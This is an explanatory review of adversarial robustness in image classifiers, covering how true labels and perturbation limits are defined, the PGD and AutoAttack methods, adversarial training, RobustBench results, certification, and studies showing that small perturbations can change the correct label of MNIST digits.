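# Unrestricted adversarial examples, ImageNet-C corruptions and norm-bounded perturbations

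## What makes an image adversarial, and who decides the right answer

An adversarial example is an image that people still read correctly but an image classifier gets wrong. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the colour values of a picture and returns one name from a fixed list of classes. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing the pixels of a correctly classified photograph by amounts too small for a person to see could make a leading classifier return a different name. Most research since then has also started from a photograph, limited how far the pixels may change, and searched within that limit for a change that causes an error.

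Other work drops the norm bound. Unrestricted attacks change colour, texture or weather, or generate a whole image from scratch. Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C apply visible distortions called corruptions (noise, blur, fog, compression) at random, without an attacker. All of these tests count errors, so they need a right answer for each image.

### The true label

The true label of an image is the class that people who see it agree it belongs to. When researchers study small perturbations, they seldom ask people to label the images. Instead, they take a photograph from a labelled collection and assume its label is correct. The collection is very often ImageNet-1k, whose validation set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes.

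In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators recheck the whole ImageNet validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes (the paper's counts suggest that the 12% includes these). Only 28,685 images, about 57%, had a single valid label that was the same as the original one. ImageNet-C consists of distorted copies of the same photographs, so it inherits their labels.

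One ImageNet photograph is labeled "computer mouse" but also shows a desk and a computer keyboard. If an attack changes the classifier's answer from "computer mouse" to "computer keyboard", the usual scoring counts this as an error, even though both answers are correct.

The new labels may also be wrong, because the annotators are not wildlife experts and the model suggestions they saw may have influenced them. One photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, which looks nearly the same to a layperson. The team confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Asking more laypeople would not have settled the label, so agreement among them is a workable standard only for classes they can tell apart.

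Researchers who do ask people apply different rules:

- Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which an attacker's image counts only if every human judge agrees that it shows a bird, or that it shows a bicycle. They chose those two classes because people hardly ever confuse them.
- Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, showed each image to five paid workers and took the majority vote, with an "N/A" button for pictures that belonged to no class.
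- Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define the label as whichever class human annotators choose most often.

If three in five people call a picture a bird, its true label is "bird" under a majority rule or a most-frequent-class rule, but it has no true label under a unanimity rule. An attack's reported success on the same images can therefore depend on the voting rule.

### How large a change is

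The perturbation set is the collection of all altered versions of an image that an attacker may submit. Most work defines it by distance from the original. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, which makes 150,528 values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write δᵢ for the change to value number i. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give the general formula for the size of the change:

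‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The most commonly used Lp norms are L2 and L∞. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. L∞, the limit as p grows, is the largest change to any one value. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose norm stays under a fixed limit ε. On ImageNet the usual L∞ limits are 4/255 and 8/255, or four and eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest in an ordinary image file.

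Now brighten a photograph by adding 20/255 to every value, and suppose that no value hits the ceiling of 1. Then:

L∞ = 20/255 ≈ 0.078

L2 = (20/255) × √150,528 ≈ 0.0784 × 388 ≈ 30.4

The change is two and a half times the looser of the usual limits. Under an L∞ limit of 8/255, the L2 distance can reach at most about 12.2. The brightened photograph therefore lies outside the perturbation set of nearly every norm-bounded study, though few people would object to it. A slightly longer exposure would have much the same effect as the brightening.

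Turning one black pixel white gives an L∞ distance of 1, the largest possible, but an L2 distance of only √3, about 1.7. This change is therefore far larger than the brightening when measured by L∞ and far smaller when measured by L2.

Neither norm depends on how the change is arranged across the image. In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) made one version of an image by adding 20 grey levels to every pixel, and another by randomly adding or subtracting 20 at each pixel. Both versions had a mean squared error of 400 and the same Lp distances from the original. The first looks like a brighter photograph and the second like heavy static. They scored 0.982 and 0.403 respectively on SSIM, an index of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images.

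The mismatch between Lp distance and human perception gets worse when an image moves slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a person but is, for most images, a large perturbation in any Lp norm. Sharif and colleagues measured two 32 × 32 pixel images that had been slightly rotated and shifted but still looked like their originals, and found that at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each had changed.

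One argument for using the L∞ norm is that digital devices round each value to a fixed step, so a change smaller than the step should carry no information. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) accepts this as reasonable but arbitrary, since human viewers also react to how many pixels change. A better reason to use norms is that they can help preserve an image's label. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that norms are easy to implement and to study mathematically, and that some preserve the original label better than others. If ε is small enough, the altered image inherits the original's label without anyone having to look at it, but a person has to check the label if there is no such limit.

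### Two definitions of an unrestricted adversarial example

Song and colleagues write f for the classifier and o for an oracle that returns the true label. In practice, the oracle is human judgement, and it covers only a set O of images that look realistic to people. They then define two kinds of adversarial example.

A perturbation-based adversarial example is an image x in O for which some test image x′ satisfies ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x). This means that the original image x′ and the altered image x have the same true label, but the classifier gets only the original right.

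An unrestricted adversarial example is any image x in O for which o(x) ≠ f(x).

Every perturbation-based example meets this second condition, so perturbation-based examples are a subset of unrestricted ones. The second condition involves no original image or distance. Song and colleagues needed such a condition because their attack searches the output of an image generator and never starts from a photograph.

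This definition also leaves out the attacker. If a classifier mislabels one in ten ordinary test photographs, and the test labels are correct, then a tenth of the test set counts as unrestricted adversarial examples, even though nobody designed them to fool the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues prefer to reserve the phrase for inputs that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. By their usage, the same photograph may or may not be adversarial, depending on who supplied it and why.

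Fazlija and colleagues use a narrower definition. They start with a photograph x that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. A transformation that no pixel-norm limit characterises then turns x into x′. They count x′ as an unrestricted adversarial example if people most often give it the same label as x, the classifier gives it a different one, and the average human rating of how modified x′ looks is within a tolerance Δ of the average rating for unaltered images. They set Δ to 0.2 in their experiments.

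Requiring a single correct label avoids the mouse-and-keyboard problem but excludes a large part of ImageNet. Requiring the classifier to get the original image right means that errors it already made don't count as successful attacks. The clause about norms applies to the method rather than the finished image, so this definition excludes norm-bounded attacks, whereas Song and colleagues include them. Attacks that limit changes to a compressed internal representation of the image, but not to its pixels, still qualify.

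The definitions differ on most images one might want to test. The classifier gets every image in the table wrong, people agree on each image's class, and ε is 8/255 under L∞.

| Image | Perturbation-based (Song and colleagues) | Unrestricted (Song and colleagues) | Unrestricted (Fazlija and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph changed under an 8/255 limit | Yes | Yes | No, a norm limit defines the method |
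| Photograph brightened by 20/255 | No | Yes | Yes, if it looks no more modified than a normal photograph |
| Photograph under dense artificial fog | No | Yes | Only if raters take the fog for weather |
| Picture generated with no original | No | Yes | No, there is no starting image |
| Untouched photograph | No | Yes | No, the starting image was already an error |

For comparing very different tests the broad definition is the handier one, provided one asks separately whether anybody was searching for the error.

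### Two uses of "semantic"

Papers on unrestricted attacks often describe the change as semantic, but "semantics" can also mean the image's class, which the attack must not change. Song and colleagues use this second meaning when they write of altering an input a great deal without changing its semantics. Fazlija and colleagues use both meanings, so their paper can seem to contradict itself on a quick read. They describe attacks that adjust semantic features of a portrait, such as hair colour, and later require "semantic preservation", meaning that the class stays the same.

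A semantic attribute is a property that people can name, such as colour, texture or weather, and that can change while the true label stays the same. Changing such an attribute can produce an adversarial example, but changing the class cannot, because the true label changes too. If somebody edits a cat into a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is right.

The list of classes determines which properties count as mere attributes. Painting a red apple green doesn't change the right answer if the class is "apple", but does if the class is a red variety. Volkov and colleagues repeatedly faced such questions, including whether a toy gun is a gun, and eventually added a separate tag for toys, drawings and other renditions. Attacks that restyle objects raise the same question, which can't be settled with a distance formula.

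### Chance and search

Suppose the perturbation set is 1,000 fog patterns laid over one photograph, and the classifier gives the right answer under 990 of them. Its accuracy is 99% when the pattern is chosen at random, but 0% when an attacker chooses it, because the attacker can always pick one of the other 10.

Accuracy under a random draw is average-case robustness, and accuracy under a search for errors is worst-case robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-C, write the two as follows, where c is a corruption drawn from a collection C, y is the label, P is a probability over test images and b is a small budget:

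average case: E over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

worst case: minimum over ‖δ‖ₚ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Read literally, the second formula uses one δ for every image. Attackers normally compute a new δ for each image, which is harder for the classifier. The formula also combines a worst-case search with a norm limit, but only by convention. Either can be used without the other, as when one searches for the worst-case fog or samples small pixel noise at random.

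In practice, searching for an image differs from drawing one by chance because the search depends on the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any procedure that ignores the defender's model draws images from a fixed distribution. The defender can collect samples from that distribution and train on them. When the attacker chooses images based on the model, every retraining changes what the attacker will submit, so the defender has no fixed distribution to sample.

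### Four senses of "natural"

An attack without a pixel limit needs some other reason for people to accept its images, and the usual claim is that they look natural. The word covers at least four properties:

- The label is kept. People still assign the picture to its old class.
- No edit is noticed. People rate the altered picture about as real as unaltered ones; this property is also called imperceptibility.
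- The origin is plausible. A camera, a lens or the weather could have produced the picture.
- The image is likely among real images. A statistical model of real photographs gives it a high probability.

Whether an image has a plausible origin is separate from whether the change is noticeable, whether the label still holds, and how likely the image is. Dense fog is ordinary weather, so its origin is plausible, but anyone who has seen the clear photograph notices it at once. The label holds only while the object is visible, and Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that fog hides an object's class more often than a change of brightness does. Foggy pictures are also presumably a small share of any photo collection, so a picture can have a plausible origin and still be unlikely. A pixel change computed against a particular classifier is nearly the reverse case, because nobody notices it and the label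 still holds, but no camera or weather would have produced that pattern.

Whether people notice a change depends on what they compare the image with. In the taxonomy of Gilmer and colleagues, the most constrained attacker must submit an image that people cannot tell from the original. Fazlija and colleagues ask whether an image looks modified when seen on its own. People could probably tell the photograph brightened by 20/255 from its original, but would probably not think it modified if they saw it alone.

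*What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) uses coin tosses to show that high probability is different from plausible origin. If a program simulates 1,000 tosses of a coin very slightly biased towards heads, the single most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, but anyone who saw that output would suspect a bug. Requiring typical probability instead of high probability does not solve the problem, because every sequence of fair coin tosses has the same probability, including 1,000 heads.

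Theis proposes U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x), where P is the distribution of real data and K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. For 1,000 heads from a fair coin, the first term is 1,000 bits and K is tiny, so U is large and the sequence looks fake. For a jumbled sequence of the same length, K is also about 1,000 bits, so U is near zero. No program can compute K in general, so Theis offers the formula as a guide to building practical measures. He also warns that a measure of realism that catches familiar flaws often fails once an optimiser searches against it, as in an attack, because the optimiser finds flaws that no one anticipated.

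What an adversarial image must look like depends on the attacker's goal. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants software to miss it but viewers to enjoy it. The streamer can crop the video heavily because the viewers are on the streamer's side. A person who walks past a guard in disguise needs a face that could be real, but the guard has no original to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a convincing real-world case where the image must be completely indistinguishable from an original, the constraint closest in spirit to the norm-bounded literature, and could not find one.

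Four questions are enough to tell these tests apart:

1. What may change in the image?
2. Does chance pick the change, or does someone search for one that causes an error?
3. What keeps the true label in place, and who has checked?
4. In which of the four senses is the result natural?

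## A norm-bounded attack on an ImageNet classifier

In a norm-bounded attack, every colour value in the photograph may change, but none by more than ε. An optimiser searches for changes that make the classifier err. Because ε is small, researchers presume that the label still holds, and they normally don't check. The result looks natural in the sense that people don't notice an edit.

### Projected gradient descent

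The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it both to attack networks and to train them. The attacker has full access to the network, including its weights.

The optimiser tries to increase a loss, usually the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. This loss rises from about 0.11 to about 2.3 as p falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The gradient of the loss contains one number for each of the image's 150,528 colour values, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly.

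The attack then runs as follows:

1. **Random start.** Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each colour value.
2. **Gradient.** Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. **Signed step.** Move each value by a fixed amount α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. **Projection.** If a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
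5. **Clipping.** Set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so that the result is a valid image.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat a fixed number of times. In one line, with θ for the network's weights, y for the label and Π for projection and clipping together:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attack increases the loss, even though its name includes "descent". The term comes from optimisation, where the convention is to minimise, and increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

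Suppose the red value of one pixel is originally 0.50 and ε = 4/255 ≈ 0.0157, so the value must stay between 0.4843 and 0.5157. Suppose also that α = 2/255 ≈ 0.0078 and the random start adds 1/255. The gradients below are made up for illustration.

| Stage | Gradient for this value | After the signed step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | – | – | 0.5039 |
| Step 1 | +0.80 | 0.5118 | 0.5118 |
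| Step 2 | +0.02 | 0.5196 | 0.5157 |
| Step 3 | −0.30 | 0.5078 | 0.5078 |

The gradient in step 2 is forty times smaller than in step 1, but the value still moves by the full 2/255 and overshoots the limit, so projection returns it to 0.5157. By step 3 the rest of the image has changed, and raising this value would now lower the loss, so the attack lowers the value instead. Clipping has no effect near 0.50. A value that started at 0.99 could rise only to 1, although the ε limit alone would allow 1.0057.

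The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size, because the L∞ limit applies to each colour value separately. Changing one value by less doesn't allow a larger change to another, so the best small step moves every value by the full α. To a first approximation, this raises the loss by α times the sum of the absolute gradients. That sum has 150,528 terms, which is a large part of why changes too small to see can together change the classifier's answer.

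An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from the original photograph. PGD is stronger because it recomputes the gradient as the image changes. To test how much its result depends on the starting point, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test pictures. The pictures came from MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. The runs ended at altered images that were far apart, yet their final losses were nearly the same. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but they granted that a few isolated perturbations with much higher loss might exist.

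### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images produced during training. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a min-max problem, where D is the distribution of labelled images and S is the set of allowed changes:

minimise over θ: E over (x, y) in D of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The minimisation outside is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each photograph in a batch, updates the weights on the results and moves to the next batch. The attack has to run again every time because the weights have changed. With three PGD steps per image, this takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training.

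If training could solve the inner problem exactly and drive the loss close to zero, no allowed change would fool the network on the images it trained on. PGD solves the problem only approximately, so the trained network has no such guarantee, but it is still far more robust than an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered (or "clean") images and 0.0% under attack. Its entry for the method of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% accuracy on clean images and 44.04% under attack.

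The loss of clean accuracy is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary versions of the same architectures. The robust models averaged 73.12% on clean images and 46.69% under attack at 4/255. Their clean accuracy averaged 8.52 percentage points below that of the ordinary versions, with individual differences ranging from 20.51 points below to 0.39 points above. Bunzel took the ordinary figures from the original training recipes rather than later, improved ones, so the loss relative to the best ordinary training is probably larger.

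Part of the explanation may be that robust classification is harder. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, because the boundary between classes must not only separate the training images but also stay some distance from each of them.

### Why a single attack flatters a model

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every change in the perturbation set. Nobody can check every change, because in an ordinary image file a limit of 4/255 allows up to nine levels for each colour value. A single photograph therefore has up to 9^150,528 allowed versions, a number with more than 143,000 digits. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no efficient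 general method is known or expected.

So researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the classifier can fail on an image, but an unsuccessful one may just have missed a perturbation that works. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack overstates the model's robustness.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many inflated robustness results to two features of ordinary PGD, one of which is its fixed step size α. The best α varies from model to model, and with a poor choice the loss levels off early, even if the attacker takes many more steps.

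The other is the cross-entropy loss, which can leave PGD with no gradient to follow. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. If three classes have logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct, its probability is about 0.87 and the gradient is informative. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but it brings the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then zero, so PGD cannot make progress and the model appears robust. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradients and gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

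They fixed both problems. Their Auto-PGD begins with a large step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best image found so far. They also introduced a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

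For the logits 5, 3 and 1, this gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying all three by 100 still gives −0.5. The loss is positive exactly when another class has a larger logit than the correct one.

Croce and Hein then combined four attacks into an ensemble called AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD on a version of the DLR loss that aims at a chosen wrong class, tried for nine wrong classes.
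- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so a defence that merely hides them doesn't stop it.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Most of the papers had appeared at leading conferences, and some had tried to follow published guidelines for careful evaluation.

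The difference is smaller for well-made ImageNet models, but it doesn't disappear. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four adversarially trained classifiers, two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-L). The figures all use the same 1,000 validation photographs and a limit of 4/255.

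| Model | Clean accuracy | After 100 steps of PGD | After AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

PGD alone overstates the accuracy of ResNet-101 by 4.3 points and that of Swin-L by 1.6, so results in older papers can't be corrected by a fixed amount. With 1,000 photographs, the sampling error on each figure is about 1.5 points, which makes the order of the two best models uncertain. Sampling error matters less for comparing the two attacks, because both used the same photographs.

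### RobustBench and the ImageNet record

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on published models under fixed perturbation limits, and the limit for ImageNet is 4/255 under L∞. Its organisers rerun the evaluation themselves rather than rely on submitted figures. They exclude classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers that behave randomly, and classifiers that solve an optimisation problem each time they label an image. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs usually make gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. They concede that these rules may bias the leaderboard against some approaches, and say they will relax the rules if reliable tests appear.

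Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a fixed test encourages defences that suit it. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which a person designs after studying a particular defence, and publishes a "best known" robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, an adaptive attack lowered one model's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, and the model lost first place. Adaptive attacks lowered two other models from 71.28% to 64.20% and from 18.50% to 7.40%. In the last case, Square Attack had beaten the gradient-based attacks by a wide margin, which is a known warning sign, since an attacker who can use gradients should do at least as well as one who can't.

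The highest published robust accuracy on ImageNet appears to be 71.0% under AutoAttack, which *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a collection of one billion images. This was a record when the paper came out, and recent comparisons don't clearly show a higher result. Of the four high-performing classifiers that Reznik and colleagues selected for their 2026 study, the most robust, Swin-L, reaches 62.3%, with 79.7% on clean images.

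These numbers are much better than zero, but the perturbation is very small, changing no colour value by more than four steps out of 255. Swin-L classifies 797 of the 1,000 clean photographs correctly and still gets 623 of those right under attack. The attack therefore flips 174 of the 797 correct answers, more than a fifth.

### Certification

A certificate proves that no allowed change can alter the classifier's answer for a given image. One simple method replaces each colour value with the interval of values it may take and carries these intervals through the network layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible final score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the classifier will answer correctly under every allowed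 change.

But a and b usually depend on the same pixels and may never reach their extremes together. When they don't, the intervals are wider than necessary, and the excess grows with every layer. Many images whose classification no attack could change therefore fail to get a certificate, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and often a very loose one.

Training a network so that its robustness is easier to prove can tighten the bound. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, and attacks alone couldn't establish it this precisely. But the same network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, against roughly 94% for an ordinary model. Randomised smoothing, another family of methods, classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives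 a guarantee from how lopsided the vote is. When Croce and Hein surveyed the field in 2020, provable defences of both kinds still trailed adversarial training on data such as CIFAR-10 when the perturbations were large.

### The case for the norm bound

Much of this depends on the norm bound. To verify that a submitted image is allowed, anyone can subtract the original and look at the largest difference. Two laboratories that both report accuracy at 4/255 have tested the same set of changes, even if one searched it better. Certification also needs a precise set, because one can't prove anything about "all changes that look natural" without first defining them.

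The bound also lets researchers give an altered image the same label as the original photograph, which Gilmer and colleagues call label propagation. AutoAttack can therefore try thousands of altered versions of each photograph without anyone having to label them. Croce and colleagues say that researchers chose the customary limits so that the label would stay correct, but some small changes still alter the right answer.

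### Whether anyone attacks this way

Gilmer and colleagues accept that the norm-bounded problem is well defined, but they object to papers presenting it as a security problem when few real attackers would follow its rules. They counted well over fifty defence papers in which the attacker receives a random photograph and may change its pixels only within a norm limit. They then examined the examples these papers give as motivation.

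The most common example is a stop sign, subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and either would work from any angle. To fool a speed camera, a driver can coat the number plate with a spray that overexposes the photograph. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car must handle a missing sign whether or not its classifier resists tiny perturbations.

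Gilmer and colleagues' strongest argument is what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the model misclassifies one. Swin-L mislabels about one clean photograph in five, so the attacker would usually need only a few tries. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, which makes a model more vulnerable to this attack. They conclude that a defence that raises ordinary test error should count as making a system less secure unless there is evidence to the contrary.

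Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this in a section of his own. He argues that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them on other models. Errors found by FGSM make up a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet an attacker can produce one almost at will. He would weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy according to how often an attacker is likely to be present.

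Bunzel's averages allow a rough version of that calculation. The robust ImageNet models get 73.12% of clean images and 46.69% of attacked images right. Ordinary models of the same design get about 81.64% of clean images right, and suppose they fail on every attacked one. If a share q of all inputs comes from a norm-bounded attacker, the two kinds of model do equally well when

81.64 × (1 − q) = 73.12 × (1 − q) + 46.69 × q

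which gives q ≈ 0.15. Adversarial training thus reduces the total number of errors only if more than about 15% of the images have been attacked in this particular way. Few photo services would see anything like that. The threshold is lower where an attacker's success costs more than an ordinary mistake, as it does at a security checkpoint, and for models that lose less clean accuracy.

The best reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that a classifier's mistakes on slightly perturbed images show a flaw in what it has learned, even if nobody exploits them. If two images look the same to everyone and show the same thing, a classifier that labels them differently is wrong about at least one. Goodfellow makes a similar point in a footnote, defending work on small perturbations as basic research that may later help with realistic threats. Gilmer and colleagues themselves note that the norm-bounded test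 began as a deliberately simple problem, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder ones.

An attacker who may change a photograph in any way that preserves its content can also make tiny pixel changes. As long as those changes preserve the label, a model's worst-case accuracy against this attacker can't be higher than against the norm-bounded one. Croce and colleagues therefore call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

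The evidence favours critics who say that robustness to norm-bounded attacks is far from sufficient. Gilmer and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, then the strongest known defence for its norm limit, to 0% by changing only background pixels, which left every digit legible. Random lines drawn across the digits also caused errors, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the network. Some robustness does carry over between norms. The record model in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* was trained against L∞ changes, but it also beat earlier L∞-trained models by about 14 points under L2 limits and 13 under L1. Robustness carries over less reliably to visible distortions. Croce and colleagues found that several L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks did much worse than an ordinary one on images with heavy fog.

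Reznik and colleagues tested more directly whether robust classifiers have learned to divide images into classes as people do. They searched an image generator for pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, such as a lion and a race car, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. They also showed the pictures to 17 other robust models that had not been used to make them. Those models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose the pictures to divide robust classifiers, so the gap is weak evidence of how such models handle everyday photographs. But the results show that a classifier can resist nearly every small change to a photograph and still separate two classes differently from most people.

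## Small perturbations that change the right answer

Accuracy under attack means little if the attack changes the right answer. In one study of handwritten digits, people gave many of the altered images a new label, even though the change to each pixel was within limits that robust classifiers of the time could withstand.

### Digits that turn into other digits

An ordinary adversarial attack changes the classifier's answer while keeping the true label the same. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) instead altered images so that the true label changed, aiming to keep the classifier's answer the same. Excessive invariance means that a classifier's answer doesn't respond to a change that matters to people.

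They chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which researchers considered norm-bounded robustness nearly solved. Its images have 28 × 28 grey pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The L∞ limit was 0.3, and the attack went as follows:

1. Take a test digit and pick a class that it could plausibly turn into. A 1, for example, always became a 7 or a 4.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize training digits of that class, and keep the version that lies closest to the test digit.
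3. Move every pixel of the test digit towards the matching pixel of that version, by at most ε.

The search doesn't use a classifier, so the same altered digits can test any classifier. A second version of the attack limits how many pixels change (the L0 distance) instead of how much each one changes. It altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits, and agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered ones. The L0 attack changed 48 labels out of 100 and the L∞ attack changed 14, if a new label needs the support of at least 70% of the people who saw the digit. The paper's main figures are 55% and 21%, apparently because they count the most common label even if fewer than 70% chose it.

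A follow-up by the same researchers, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), added a limit of 0.4 and a set of hand-made images. One of the researchers used an image editor that enforced the limit to redraw 50 test digits until each looked like a different digit. The table gives the share of altered digits that people gave a new label.

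| How the digits were made | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic attack | 21% | 37% |
| Edited by hand | 26% | 88% |

At a perturbation bound of 0.4, a person using an image editor changed the correct label more than twice as often as the algorithm did, so the algorithm's results understate how many labels can change.

Next they tested a certified classifier, whose makers had proved that it returns the test-set label for at least 87% of the MNIST test digits under every change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic digits at that limit, it returned the original label 96 times. It agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%), and on 12% of the hand-edited digits, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The proof is correct, but the unchanged answer it guarantees is wrong when the perturbation changes the right answer.

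Jacobsen and colleagues describe a toy classifier that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the digit. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so rounding barely reduces accuracy. If an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.4 or lowers a white pixel from 1 to 0.6, rounding restores the original value. The classifier is therefore extremely robust under L∞. But a person can easily see a 0.4 grey stroke on black, so an attacker can add grey strokes that turn a 1 into a 4, and the classifier will still label the image a 1.

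The normal test set doesn't expose the flaw because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and none look like the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues argue that such tidy datasets contain "overly robust" features, which predict the label and survive large changes but which people don't use to recognise digits. For instance, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in MNIST, but presumably poorly in handwriting generally. Training on rotated and shifted digits makes such features less useful. Models trained this way agreed with people more often, but those also trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended model.

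### Why no single limit works

Suppose a test image shows a 3. The nearest image that people would call a 5 is at distance 5 from it, but people would still see a 3 in another image at distance 8, perhaps the same 3 moved sideways.

A model trained to withstand changes up to ε = 4 can still misread the shifted 3, so ordinary adversarial examples remain. Raising the limit to 9 covers the shifted 3, but the model is then trained to answer "3" for everything within 9, including the 5. The better this training works, the more reliably the model gets the 5 wrong. Any limit large enough to include the shifted 3 also includes the 5. Tramèr and colleagues call the first failure excessive sensitivity and the second excessive invariance.

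The problem would disappear if every image with the same label were closer than every image with a different label. But anyone who had such a distance could classify every new image correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. Their result holds for any measure of distance, not only Lp norms. The proof doesn't rule out a classifier that gets both images right, as people do. The conflict arises only when a classifier is trained to give the same answer everywhere within a fixed distance.

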